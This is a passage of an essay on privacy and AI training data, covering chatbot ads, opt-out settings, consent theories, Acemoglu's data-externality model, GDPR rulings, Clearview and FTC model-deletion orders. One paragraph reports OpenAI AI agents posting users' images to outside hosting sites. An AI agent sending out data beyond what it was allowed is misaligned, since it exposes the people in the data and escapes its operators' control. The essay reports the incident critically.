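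OpenAI says it doesn't do what the researchers did. Its ads appear below the answer, and it says they do not influence the answer. That promise matters because the experiment suggests that a company could gain far more influence by mixing paid promotion into its answers than by improving its predictions, and that users would probably not notice. A company that earns money from ad clicks also has a continuing reason to weaken the separation between ads and other content, as Google did when it gradually made its search ads look more like ordinary results.

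### Tests that would settle the rest

OpenAI could measure how much it can steer users by running an experiment on its own service. It would randomly assign free users to see no ads, ads based only on the current conversation, or ads also based on their past chats, and then compare what the three groups bought. The difference between the last two groups would be the effect of using past chats. If it were close to zero, OpenAI would have little commercial reason to use old conversations for advertising, and Zuboff's claim that the business needs ever more data would be wrong in this case.

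The experiment would have to measure total spending. If people who saw ads bought one brand of mattress instead of another, that would support Lucas's view that advertising mostly moves money between sellers. If they bought mattresses they otherwise wouldn't have, the ads would have changed their behaviour in the sense Zuboff fears. Meta could run the same experiment with Meta AI, and a regulator would need to see both companies' full results, because each has an interest in telling advertisers that the effect is large and the public that it is small.

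Without the companies' help, outsiders could test the promise that ads don't influence chatbots' answers. They would open many accounts, some with ads and some without, ask each the same questions, and count how often the answers recommended advertisers. Answers vary between attempts, so the test would need thousands of questions. Outsiders would also need to repeat it every few months, since a company can change its chatbot's instructions in an afternoon.

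## Making the people who supply data responsible

Ordinary users can't run experiments like these on a chatbot company, but they can change their settings, and many people advise them to. In October 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, published separate guides to refusing AI training, social media, big companies' software and the major operating systems. Its *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) tells readers they have "some options for control".

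Advice like this treats a person as a user who accepted a company's terms. Other descriptions treat the same person as a photographer who chose an open licence, or as a worker who deserves a wage. Each description fits some people, but each also makes the supplier of the data responsible for something, so the supplier is easy to blame when something goes wrong. These descriptions are little help to people who supplied nothing, such as the sister in the post about an illness or the boy in Las Vegas.

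### Settings and opt-outs

Most big chatbot companies train on users' conversations unless users opt out. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compares 28 policy documents from six developers. All six developers trained on chats. On 2 December 2026, AI Policy Log's *AI opt-out checker*, a small tracker that relies on companies' own pages, listed 15 of 27 AI tools as training by default. Business customers often get the opposite default. OpenAI, for example, doesn't train on a company's ChatGPT conversations unless the company opts in.

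| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default for personal accounts | Trains on chats | Trains on chats | Trains on chats |
| How to refuse | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone", or file a request on OpenAI's privacy site | Turn off the training switch | Turn off "Keep Activity" |
| What the company may still do | Train on any conversation the user rates | Keep chats for 30 days, and feedback for five years | Make anonymised data from chats, and use chats to answer the user and protect the public |

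The exceptions to an opt-out are easy to miss. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that opting out covers only new conversations, and that rating an answer lets OpenAI train on the whole conversation. So a man who has opted out but clicks thumbs-down because ChatGPT got his sister's illness wrong may have let OpenAI train on everything he wrote about her in that conversation. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, has a separate setting for the files and programs it works with, which opting out in ChatGPT doesn't change.

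Anthropic says it trains on chats "if you choose to allow us to". That description is generous, because when Anthropic introduced the change in 2025, existing users saw a large "Accept" button above a smaller switch that was already on. Users who clicked the button without turning off the switch agreed to let Anthropic train on their chats and keep them for five years instead of 30 days. They can still delete a conversation to keep it out of future training.

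In 2025, *User Privacy and Large Language Models* found no clear way for Gemini users to refuse to let Google use their data to improve its AI, but by May 2026 Google was telling them that they could control this with a setting. With the setting off, human reviewers may still help with safety checks. Which?, the British consumer organisation, warns that Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, after separating them from the user's account.

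These controls are better than they used to be. When OpenAI first offered an opt-out in 2023, users who took it also lost their chat history, The Decoder reported. But people can't easily confirm that a setting hasn't changed. In September 2026, Hacker News users complained that they had switched ChatGPT's training off and later found it on again. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a post on a blog critical of AI, collects these complaints and notes that several European users had seen no change. OpenAI said that it respects opt-outs but didn't explain the reports. They may describe a fault affecting a few accounts, but a thread of complaints can't show how many.

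None of the three companies seems to have published how many of its users refuse. Online advertising offers a rough comparison. Americans can use an industry scheme called AdChoices to refuse ads based on their browsing, and the marketing researcher Garrett Johnson and two colleagues found in 2020 that people who had opted out accounted for only 0.23 per cent of ad impressions. ChatGPT's switch is easier to find than AdChoices, so the share who refuse is probably higher, but a great many people must still be leaving the default in place.

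Opting out of training can make a difference. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had sent data from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites. The data included 53 images from ChatGPT users, which the agents had posted on image-hosting sites as unlisted links. According to Mills's *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (2026), the images came from users who had not opted out.

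It would still be strange to blame those users, who had agreed, at most, to improve the model. Nobody reading that phrase would expect a program to post their pictures on the internet. Four days later, Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, told readers how to opt out on the main chatbots. The advice was sensible, but it gave users more work because of something OpenAI's software had done.

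### Solove on managing one's own privacy

Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, calls this approach "privacy self-management". The law gives people rights to notice and choice, and expects them to weigh the costs and benefits of each use of their data. Once they consent, almost any use becomes legitimate. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), Solove accepts that any privacy law needs some self-management, but thinks it can't be the main way to protect privacy.

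Solove's best argument is that a person decides about one service at a time, whereas the harm often comes from combining the data. Someone might tell a chatbot about a lump, ask it a month later to compare life insurance, and then ask it to draft a letter to an employer about time off. Each conversation may seem harmless, but anyone who could read all three would know something she never decided to disclose. To choose well, she would have to foresee how every company that holds data about her might combine it. Public Citizen's *Dan Solove takes on the privacy paradox* summarises his later view that this is "a vast, complex, and never-ending project".

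People tell pollsters that privacy matters and then hand over their data for a free service. Some economists and companies infer from this that people don't care very much about privacy. Solove replies that a decision about particular data in a particular setting tells us little about how much someone values privacy in general. A person who knows she can't manage all of her privacy decisions may reasonably give up trying.

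Solove points out that if the law decided for everyone instead, it would take away choices people want to make. Some users are happy for a company to learn from their chats, and the women in JAFFE, a set of posed photographs from Kyushu, wanted to help with research. A ban would protect people who never read the terms, but it would also overrule those who want to take part.

To get round this problem, Solove has since proposed that the law accept that privacy consent is mostly "fictitious" and stop trying to make it real (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *Dan Solove on Privacy Regulation*). Consent would give companies less power than it does now, and companies would owe duties to people whether or not they had agreed. Under such a rule, OpenAI might be allowed to train on a user's picture if she didn't find the opt-out switch, but it would still be responsible for letting the picture reach a public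 website.

Opt-outs matter to companies partly because they weaken complaints. In 2025, a Cologne court let Meta go ahead with training on public posts, and counted users' chance to object in the company's favour. But opt-outs don't protect a woman whose brother types information about her, because her own settings, if she has any, cover only what she types herself.

### The photographer who chose an open licence

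In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset of about a million photographs that it hoped would make face recognition fairer. Researchers had shown that commercial face analysis made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. IBM took the photographs, all under Creative Commons licences, from the same Yahoo collection of Flickr pictures that supplied MegaFace. It added measurements of each face, such as skin colour and the distances between features, along with estimates of age and sex.

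NBC News traced some of the photographers that March. Greg Peverill-Conti, a public relations executive in Boston, had more than 700 pictures in the dataset and said the people in them had no idea they were being used this way. IBM said anyone could opt out, but it asked for links to the pictures and had not published a list of the ones it had used.

There is a case for holding the photographer partly responsible. Peverill-Conti knew the people he photographed, or had at least met them, and only he could easily have asked their permission. Flickr also let him reserve all his rights, and he chose not to. Anyone who posts recognisable pictures of other people's children under an open licence makes a decision on their behalf, and they may fairly complain to that person about it.

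But his decision didn't cover everything IBM needed permission for. His licence covered copying, and as Lyons points out about this dataset, permission to copy is not the informed consent of the person shown. The licence also didn't mention measuring anyone's skull. Many Flickr users chose their licences in the 2000s, when software could not reliably pick a stranger out of a large crowd, so they could hardly have considered that risk. They also couldn't later withdraw a Creative Commons licence from anyone already relying on it.

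IBM's opt-out made matters worse for the person in the picture. To opt out, she would have had to hear about the dataset, guess that it included a particular photographer's pictures, and find the right link, probably by asking him. That left her dependent on someone she never chose to represent her, possibly a stranger or an estranged husband.

IBM's aim was good, and the people most likely to benefit were those whom existing systems served badly. That was a reason to build a diverse dataset, but it didn't excuse IBM from asking permission. At the hypothetical price of a dollar per photograph from the earlier example of a scrupulous company, asking and paying would have cost about $1 million, in a year when IBM's revenue was about $77 billion.

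### Wages for data

The other way to treat suppliers of data is to pay them. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) argue that companies wrongly treat user data as a free resource, when users help to make it. In their view, because users are not paid, they have no reason to produce good data, the gains go to a few companies, and people fear that AI will take their jobs and give them nothing back.

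The five of them also explained the proposal in *Should we treat data as labor?*, an article for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They use everyday examples such as tagging a friend in a birthday picture or reviewing a barbershop. They think data is cheap because there are so few big buyers, which puts Google and Facebook in a position similar to that of a town's only employer, who can keep wages low. Users would therefore need "data labor unions", which could call a strike and vouch for the quality of their members' data. The article also raises the idea of a minimum data wage.

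This description is kinder to suppliers than the other two, since it treats them as people who are owed money rather than people who should have read the terms. It is also right about bargaining power. But prices in recent deals suggest that most people's wages would be tiny. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google was paying Reddit about $60 million a year for its posts, and that Freepik, a picture library, had licensed most of its 200 million images for 2 to 4 cents each. That year HarperCollins offered some authors a deal worth $5,000 a book. Neon, the call-recording app, paid its users by the minute.

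| Material | Price | Worked out per item or person | Who got the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts and comments | About $60 million a year | A third of a cent for each of about 17 billion items, or 22 cents a year for each of 267 million weekly users | Reddit |
| Freepik pictures | 2 to 4 cents each | $20 to $40 for a thousand pictures | Freepik |
| HarperCollins books | $5,000 each for three years | $2,500 to the author, or about $830 a year | Publisher and author, half each |
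| Phone calls between Neon users | 30 cents a minute | $18 an hour | People who used the app |

Books and calls sell for substantial sums because buyers want those particular items or need someone to make new ones. Ordinary posts earn almost nothing. At Freepik's top price, all 3.3 million photographs in MegaFace would have been worth about $132,000, or 20 cents for each of the 672,057 people in the dataset. In practice the money would go to the 48,383 account holders, who hold the copyright, and they would get $2.74 each. People who appear in the photographs but didn't post them, such as the nephew of the uncle in Las Vegas, would receive nothing.

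Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues could fairly answer that these are the low prices they complain about, and that a union would raise them. But company revenue limits how far they could rise. If OpenAI shared its whole revenue, about $50 billion a year, among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, each would get about $42 a year, and nothing would be left for computers, staff, or the people who wrote the web pages used to train ChatGPT.

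Wages would also do some harm, because a company that pays for conversations gives people a reason to say more, and much of what they say is about somebody else. The man with the sick sister would earn a little for describing her symptoms in detail, though she would be better off if he didn't. Neon's users faced a similar choice whenever they called someone who didn't have the app.

### Why one refusal does so little

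Low prices for personal data don't prove that people care little about privacy. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) presents an economic model in which the price of data falls because people's data reveals things about others. In the simplest version, which has two people, one of them achieves little by refusing to share their data.

In a simple example, a company wants to know a trait of each of two sisters, Ana and Bea, such as their risk of a hereditary illness. The company's initial uncertainty about each trait has a variance of 1. Each sister's data gives her own trait plus a random error, also with variance 1. The correlation between the traits is r, which ranges from 0 for strangers with nothing in common to 1 for people whose traits always match.

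If the company has only Ana's data, it removes half of its uncertainty about her, because half of the variation in her data is the trait and half is error. If it has only Bea's data, it still learns something about Ana:

uncertainty about Ana removed by Bea's data alone = r² / 2

uncertainty about Ana removed by both sisters' data = 2 / (4 − r²)

The difference between the two is what Ana's own data adds.

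| Correlation r | Bea's data alone | Both sisters' data | What Ana's data adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

If the sisters have nothing in common, Ana's refusal keeps the company from learning anything about her. At a correlation of 0.9, her refusal withholds only about a third of what the company would otherwise have learned about her, because the company can infer the rest from Bea's data.

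In the model, a company pays a person just enough to make up for the additional privacy she loses by sharing her own data. Suppose that removing all the uncertainty about a sister is worth $1 to the company, and that each sister would pay $2 to prevent it. The company should leave them alone, since they value their privacy more than it values the information. But with a correlation of 0.9, Bea's data has already taken 81 cents' worth of Ana's privacy. Ana would lose only another 44 cents' worth by sharing her own data, so she accepts 44 cents for it. Bea reasons the same way, and each loses $1.25 of privacy for a payment of 44 cents. The company pays 89 cents for information worth $1.25 to it.

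Ana is not careless for selling so cheaply, because she would be no better off refusing on her own. She would be better off if she and Bea both refused. Ana would then lose a full dollar's worth of privacy by selling, so 44 cents would not be enough to persuade her. To break the agreement, the company would have to pay one sister $1 and the other 44 cents, which is more than the information is worth to it. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the company can steer people towards the outcome it prefers, which is realistic for a platform whose users have never met. These sums are a good argument for data labor unions, though a pact between two sisters is much easier to keep than one among a billion strangers.

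Acemoglu and colleagues also consider two groups of ten people, one that cares very little about privacy and one that cares a lot. Even a weak correlation between the groups can make the whole market do more harm than good. Adding a second company doesn't solve the problem, because data is still priced too low when platforms compete, and they may collect even more of it.

The model is about learning facts about individuals, so it fits advertising better than AI training. In AI training, Ana's refusal has little effect for the simpler reason that almost anyone else's words or photographs can replace hers.

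### Whether contributing makes people responsible

Zuboff has remarked that almost everything we do now contributes to the system. Taken by itself, this could sound like an accusation. If people keep surveillance capitalism going through their searches, posts and purchases, perhaps they share the blame for it, as some people think a sweatshop's customers do.

Zuboff's remark is better read as excusing people than as blaming them. If she were blaming them, she would also be blaming the students whom the Colorado researchers photographed, who contributed to a face dataset by walking to class. We ordinarily blame people for a harm only if they could have known about it and could have avoided it without unreasonable difficulty, and Zuboff thinks the companies have made both very hard. *Privacy has been extinguished. It is now a zombie* (2023), an interview with her in The Irish Times, makes the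 point that individuals cannot "realistically opt out by themselves".

As an excuse, though, it is too broad. The students were merely visible, while the uncle published a picture of someone else's child. The man asking a chatbot about his sister could have taken a few seconds to leave out her name or use a temporary chat, which ChatGPT doesn't train on. The sisters in the model are also partly to blame, since each does most of the damage to the other's privacy by selling her own data.

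These people owe something to the particular person they exposed, but that doesn't mean they owe an apology for the industry. The man may have been thoughtless towards his sister, but he didn't decide to keep millions of conversations for five years. The company did, and his carelessness doesn't reduce its responsibility. Likewise, even if Chris Scheufele is right that people who post in public should expect copying, the Washington researchers could still have wronged his wife.

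More hopefully, Zuboff's remark also implies that a business that depends on everybody's contributions would be in trouble if everybody withheld them, so a union or a strike makes sense even when a single refusal doesn't. She wants the law to protect people, and speaks of a "right to sanctuary" that they would have without needing to organise or find the right setting.

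## Making companies and dataset makers responsible

Zuboff's right to sanctuary would make whoever wants the data justify using it. For example, before training on a man's chats about his sister's illness, a company would have to show that it was entitled to use her medical history. European data protection law already works partly this way. American law mostly doesn't, but American regulators have made several companies destroy models trained on data the companies should not have used.

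### Why Zuboff wants abolition

Zuboff calls the collection of personal data theft, so she sees little point in reforming how companies do it. In *Shoshana Zuboff on Building an Internet That Lets Democracy Flourish* (Perrigo, 2021), she says there is "no tweaking any of this". She wants people to have rights to decide what becomes data, how others share it and for what purpose. In *You Are Now Remotely Controlled*, a New York Times essay from January 2020, she proposes banning companies from secretly taking private experience and outlawing markets in predictions of people's behaviour, as governments already outlaw markets in human organs.

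An advertising company would be subject to both of Zuboff's bans, on secretly taking people's data and on selling predictions about them. A company that trains a chatbot on users' conversations and charges a subscription would be subject only to the ban on taking, because it sells no predictions. Zuboff's remedies therefore need that ban to cover AI training, but it is the harder one to write. Lawmakers would have to decide whether taking data is secret when a company has disclosed its plans in terms that hardly anybody reads.

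The word "theft" also doesn't fully justify the prohibition Zuboff wants. Taking someone's bicycle is theft because the owner didn't agree; with her agreement, it would be a loan. By that reasoning, better consent forms would be a good remedy after all. Her comparison with child labour supports a ban much better, since a parent's signature doesn't make it acceptable to send a seven-year-old to a factory. But then she has to show that consent to data collection is worthless even when people give it. Her reasons are that companies make hidden inferences and that people can't do without the services. These are strong reasons in the case of a search engine, but they hardly apply to the women who sat for JAFFE.

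The sister's case doesn't depend on this, because her brother can't consent for her on any form. Both of Zuboff's comparisons support a ban on training on people's data without their own agreement, but not a ban on all training, which she doesn't ask for. She told Perrigo that data could help cure diseases and improve cities once the present business was gone.

She still sees a use for regulation in the meantime. In a 2023 interview with The Irish Times, she said she hoped the EU's new laws on digital platforms would be stepping stones, because they would send inspectors into companies whose workings regulators couldn't see.

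Europe already has one ban of the kind she wants. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited the use of AI to build or expand face recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, even if people consent or can opt out. However, the European Commission's guidelines exclude pictures that a developer uses only to train or test a model, if nobody in them is identified. The ban therefore covers a searchable gallery like Clearview AI's but might not cover a new dataset like MegaFace.

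### How a company justifies training in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, puts its duties on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to use the data. A controller needs a legal ground for everything it does with personal data and must be able to prove that it has one. Consent is one ground. Another, "legitimate interests", lets a controller use data without consent if it passes a three-step test.

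Meta relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis for training AI on the public posts of its adult European users. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an emergency order to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to start.

| Step | Question | The Cologne court's answer |
|---|---|---|
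| Interest | Does the controller want something lawful and specific? | Yes. Developing AI is a legitimate aim |
| Necessity | Could it get the same result with less personal data? | No. Nothing less intrusive would work as well |
| Balance | Do the interests of the people in the data outweigh the controller's? | No, because of the precautions Meta had taken |

The main dispute was over how to balance the competing interests. The court accepted that the training would affect a large number of people, including children and people who had posted nothing themselves, and that some of the data would be sensitive. It weighed this against the facts that the posts were already public, that Meta had announced its plans in 2024, and that the training data would not include identifiers such as users' names and email addresses. Users could also object or make their posts non-public.

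That last precaution matters more than it seems to, because the law required Meta to justify its use of the data, and Meta did so partly by pointing to something users could do. The court gave even less protection to people whom others had written about. European law generally forbids the use of health data without a special justification, but the court held that, for sensitive details about third parties, this ban took effect only when the person concerned asked Meta to remove them. It borrowed the rule from a case about search engines, where people can find links about themselves by searching for their own names. They can't search Meta's training data for posts about their illnesses.

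The judges were deciding an emergency application, so they examined the facts only briefly, and a court with more time might decide differently. The ruling still contrasts with one that the EU's Court of Justice gave in July 2023, also about Meta. That court held that Facebook could not rely on legitimate interests to show people personalised ads without their consent, because users of a free service couldn't reasonably expect it. Judges have applied the same test more strictly to Zuboff's main example than to AI training, which gives some support to the view that training is a different activity. Personalised advertising needs a profile of each person, while the Cologne court counted it in Meta's favour that the company planned to leave identifiers out.

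### The proposed rules for AI training

European lawmakers may soon make the Cologne court's approach explicit. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The part that postpones duties under the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the data protection part is still under negotiation. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position.

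The Council's text would add an Article 88bis to the GDPR, under which controllers could rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Daten-Omnibus* that many companies already do this, though their legal authority is disputed, and that the balancing test would still apply because it is part of that ground. Controllers would also have to respect people's right to object, whatever legal ground they used. The new exception would not allow companies to deliberately collect health data or other sensitive data for training. If they found sensitive data that had been included incidentally, they would have to delete it or, if deletion was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

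The campaign group noyb, founded by the Austrian privacy lawyer Max Schrems, reads the same article as a near-total exemption. noyb's *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026) argues that companies could use chats and posts from decades ago, including those about people who were never customers, and that the Council's safeguards only repeat existing duties. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), Schrems says that everything people have ever entered into digital systems "becomes fair game".

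Cornelißen's reading fits the text better, since the article refers to a legal ground that includes the balancing test. But noyb's worry is reasonable in practice. Once legislators have said that legitimate interests can cover AI development, a regulator will find it harder to decide that one company's training fails the test. For the sister, the proposed rules on sensitive data would be a small improvement on the Cologne ruling, because if the company found the post about her illness, it would have to act even if she hadn't complained. But it would have less reason to look, since it has to delete only what it finds.

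The Council also wants to add to the GDPR much the same rule on coded data that the Court of Justice applied in 2025. The GDPR might then not apply when a developer trains on coded patient records bought from a hospital, as long as the developer can't identify the patients and doesn't pass the records to anyone who can.

noyb says that Germany backed the Council's position, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against it, along with Austria and Estonia. Germany was not mainly defending the people in the data. According to Cornelißen, its chief complaint was that the text protected trade secrets too weakly, which is the kind of protection that Kapczynski thinks helped to create the problem.

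None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it start negotiating with the Council and the Commission. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in early October, in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, that the camps in Parliament still disagreed widely.

### Clearview and the reach of the law

The case of Clearview AI shows that a legal duty achieves little when nobody can enforce it. In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French regulators each fined the company €20 million for scraping people's faces, and the Dutch regulator fined it another €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and says that European law doesn't apply to it. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, arguing that Clearview had ignored the regulators.

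Clearview did contest its British penalty. The UK's Information Commissioner fined it more than £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction, a higher tribunal partly reversed that ruling in October 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard Clearview's appeal from 19 to 21 October 2026.

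The appeal depends partly on what counts as monitoring, a question that also divides people over Zuboff's theory. British law applies to a foreign company if it monitors the behaviour of people in the UK. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview denies doing this and argues that an order to delete data could end its business. The company sells searches that show who somebody is and where else their picture has appeared, and its customers use the results to watch people. If the court accepts that this is not monitoring, the Commissioner can still argue that Clearview's work relates to its customers' monitoring. Clearview answers that those customers are foreign governments, which British data protection law can't regulate. The campaign group Privacy International replies that a private contractor can't claim a government's immunity.

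In the United States, the strongest tool was the Illinois law on face scans, which lets people sue. To settle a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union, Clearview agreed in 2022 to stop selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide and, for five years, to anyone in Illinois, including the police. This settlement is closer to what Zuboff wants than any of the fines, because it closed part of the market.

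A separate group of lawsuits ended with Clearview offering people a share of the company, because it could not afford to pay millions of them. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Privacy Equity Deal Could Collapse on Process Issue* (2026) puts the stake at roughly 23 per cent. People could turn the stake into money if Clearview went public or was liquidated, or if a court-appointed official sold it. The stake was worth about $52 million at Clearview's January 2024 valuation of $225 million.

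The arrangement gave the people in the database a financial interest in Clearview's success, since they would get more if it sold more searches of their faces. Public Citizen, the American consumer group whose lawyers represented objectors, argued that class members would in effect have to endorse the conduct they had sued over, and might still receive nothing. The settlement also did nothing to stop the scraping.

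A judge approved the settlement in March 2025, but the Seventh Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, threw it out on 13 July. It did so on the narrow ground that people in Illinois, California, New York and Virginia would have received much more than everybody else, whom nobody had represented in the negotiations. The Illinois State Bar Association's *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026) notes that the court found no substantive fault with payment in shares or with the lack of an order against Clearview. The case has gone back to the lower court, where the parties could agree on a similar settlement with better representation.

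### Making a company delete its model

In January 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, announced a settlement with Everalbum, a Californian company whose app, Ever, stored people's photographs. A feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them was on by default for most users, who couldn't turn it off. According to the FTC, Everalbum combined millions of faces from users' photographs with public datasets to develop face recognition, which it then sold to businesses under the name Paravision. It also kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them.

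Everalbum paid nothing, but it had to delete those photographs and any face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, said the company had to give up the "fruits of its deception" and criticised earlier settlements that had let Google and Facebook keep theirs. The FTC had ordered the deletion of algorithms once before, in its 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, which was by then bankrupt, and it issued several more such orders after the Everalbum case.

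| Year | Company | The FTC's complaint | What the company had to destroy | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | WW, formerly Weight Watchers | Its diet app collected children's data without their parents' permission | The data and any algorithms built with it | $1.5 million |
| 2023 | Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company | Staff watched customers' private videos, and Ring trained algorithms on videos without consent | Videos it had unlawfully reviewed, and models derived from them | $5.8 million |
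| 2023 | Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | Its face recognition wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves | The pictures and algorithms developed from them | None, but a five-year ban on face recognition |
| 2024 | Avast, an antivirus company | It sold its users' browsing records | The records and algorithms derived from them | $16.5 million |

Model deletion has an advantage over most privacy remedies because nobody has to prove what information a model retains. Everalbum's model may have kept nothing recoverable about any particular user, but the FTC made the company delete it because the company shouldn't have profited from the pictures.

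However, deletion alone is a weak deterrent. Suppose a model will earn a company $20 million over its life, and regulators catch one such company in five, on average halfway through. Each company caught loses the remaining $10 million, so the average loss across all such companies is $2 million, and breaking the rules is still very profitable. The fines in the table would make little difference to a company the size of Amazon.

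The remedy also gets harder to use as models become more expensive. Everalbum trained its models largely on its own users' photographs, but a chatbot's training data contains the words of hundreds of millions of people. A regulator that found one unlawful batch would have to decide whether to destroy an expensive model that many people relied on. It could instead order the company to leave that batch out of the next model. This would cost the company little, because the batch would be easy to replace, but it would at least stop the company from using that data.

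Most of the FTC's cases began with a broken promise or a breach of the special rules on children's data. A company that states openly in its terms that it trains on users' chats hasn't deceived anyone in the legal sense. Europe's rules are broader because a controller has to justify the training itself. The European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion lists erasing a model among the steps a regulator may take when a developer has trained it unlawfully.

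### Viljoen's case for collective rules

The FTC treated Everalbum's users as the victims, but a face recognition model mostly affects other people. Salomé Viljoen, a law professor at the University of Michigan, develops this point in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Yale Law Journal, 2021). She argues that companies collect data mainly to learn how people resemble one another, so they can use what they know about one group to decide how to treat another.

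Viljoen calls the relation between a person and the company that collects her data vertical, and the relations between people whom the data links horizontal. Privacy law deals almost entirely with the vertical relation. In one of her examples, a man's pictures of his tattoo help to train a system that police use to spot gang members, and the system may lead them to stop a different man with a similar tattoo. The first man might have agreed to everything and even been paid, but the second man has no claim under a law based on consent, because the company never collected anything from him.

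Viljoen's point that data about some people also affects others applies well to AI training. The Imperial College model trained on Microsoft's celebrity pictures could usually identify people who were not in them, and asking every celebrity for permission would not have protected those people. Viljoen rejects both of the usual reforms, giving people more control over their data and paying them for it, because both leave out the people whom the data affects indirectly.

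Viljoen proposes that democratic institutions should decide which uses of data are acceptable, weighing the interests of everyone affected. This would sometimes allow more collection than Zuboff's theory suggests. Viljoen compares a private water company that records household use for profit with a public body that collects the same records to manage a drought. Zuboff would mainly ask whether the company took the data from people without a real choice. Under Viljoen's proposal, the public body may be entitled to the records even if some households would rather refuse, provided that households have a say in the rules and the body uses the records for the shared purpose.

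A majority can be careless with a minority's data. Voters might approve police use of everyone's photographs if they expected the police to stop other people. Viljoen answers that a legitimate process has to take account of the people at risk, which is right but leaves most of the details to whoever designs the process. Individual rights would still be useful for limiting what a majority could approve. Zuboff's view falls somewhere between individual rights and collective decisions. Perrigo quotes her on people's rights to decide what becomes data, but two years later The Irish Times quoted her as wanting laws that let societies decide.

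### Others in the chain

Holding only companies responsible would leave out many of the people who made the datasets. One university produced MegaFace, and another photographed students through a window for a dataset. Under the GDPR, a university is a controller just as a company is, but it gets exemptions for research. The Council's text would add more exemptions and define scientific research by general principles, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). That could be a serious gap, because a company can use a dataset that a university was allowed to make for research.

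A university that publishes a dataset to anyone who clicks a button can foresee this, and should answer for it. It could keep the pictures on its own computers and let researchers run their programs there. JAFFE's terms of use gave Lyons something to enforce, but MS-Celeb-1M's terms didn't stop anybody.

Firms that reuse a dataset are responsible for what they do with it, even if someone else compiled it. In a 2019 case about a clothing website with a Facebook "Like" button, the EU's Court of Justice held that the site's operator shared responsibility with Facebook for collecting and passing on visitors' data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. It seems fair to divide responsibility for datasets in the same way. Yahoo is responsible for releasing the pictures, the Washington researchers for copying them, and SenseTime for whatever it did with its copy. The European Data Protection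 Board adds that a company using somebody else's model should check whether the developer trained it lawfully.

Governments are harder to hold responsible because they are customers as well as lawmakers. Clearview would have much less reason to scrape faces if police forces refused to buy searches. Cushing and Masnick, on the news site Techdirt, describe US Immigration and Customs Enforcement as a paying customer. By contrast, Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 because officers had used Clearview without authorisation. The fine was small, but the police couldn't ignore the regulator, as Clearview could when it was fined. Regulating the buyer may be the most practical way to deal with a seller in another country.

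People who post about others also have some legal responsibility, at least in Europe. In 2003 the European Court of Justice considered the case of Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish church whose web page mentioned a colleague's injured foot. The court held that the reference to the injury was health data, and that the exemption for private and household activities did not apply because anyone on the internet could read the page. Someone who publishes a post about a sister's illness is in a similar position. The exemption probably covers someone who describes the illness to a chatbot in private, but it does not cover the company that provides the chatbot.

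This division is sensible because it treats the brother's conversation as family life and the company's training run as a business, without requiring anyone to believe that the brother behaved well. A defender of Zuboff can accept this and still think regulating companies should come first, since a rule for a few large developers would protect more people than millions of complaints against relatives.

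### Whether strict rules protect the largest companies

Another objection is that strict rules would help the companies they target. If the law stopped developers from scraping, Meta would still have its users' posts and Google its search records, while a new company would have no such data. Some evidence for this comes from advertising. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15 per cent just after the GDPR took effect in 2018. Small suppliers lost more business than large ones, and market concentration rose by about 17 per cent. But by the end of that year websites were using as many suppliers as before, so at least the drop in the number of suppliers was temporary.

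noyb makes nearly the opposite argument about the Omnibus, that loose rules help the largest companies. Most European firms have neither Google's store of data nor its money, so permission to train on whatever one holds is worth most to Google. The two arguments are compatible, because each depends on treating the data a company already has more kindly than the data it would need to get.

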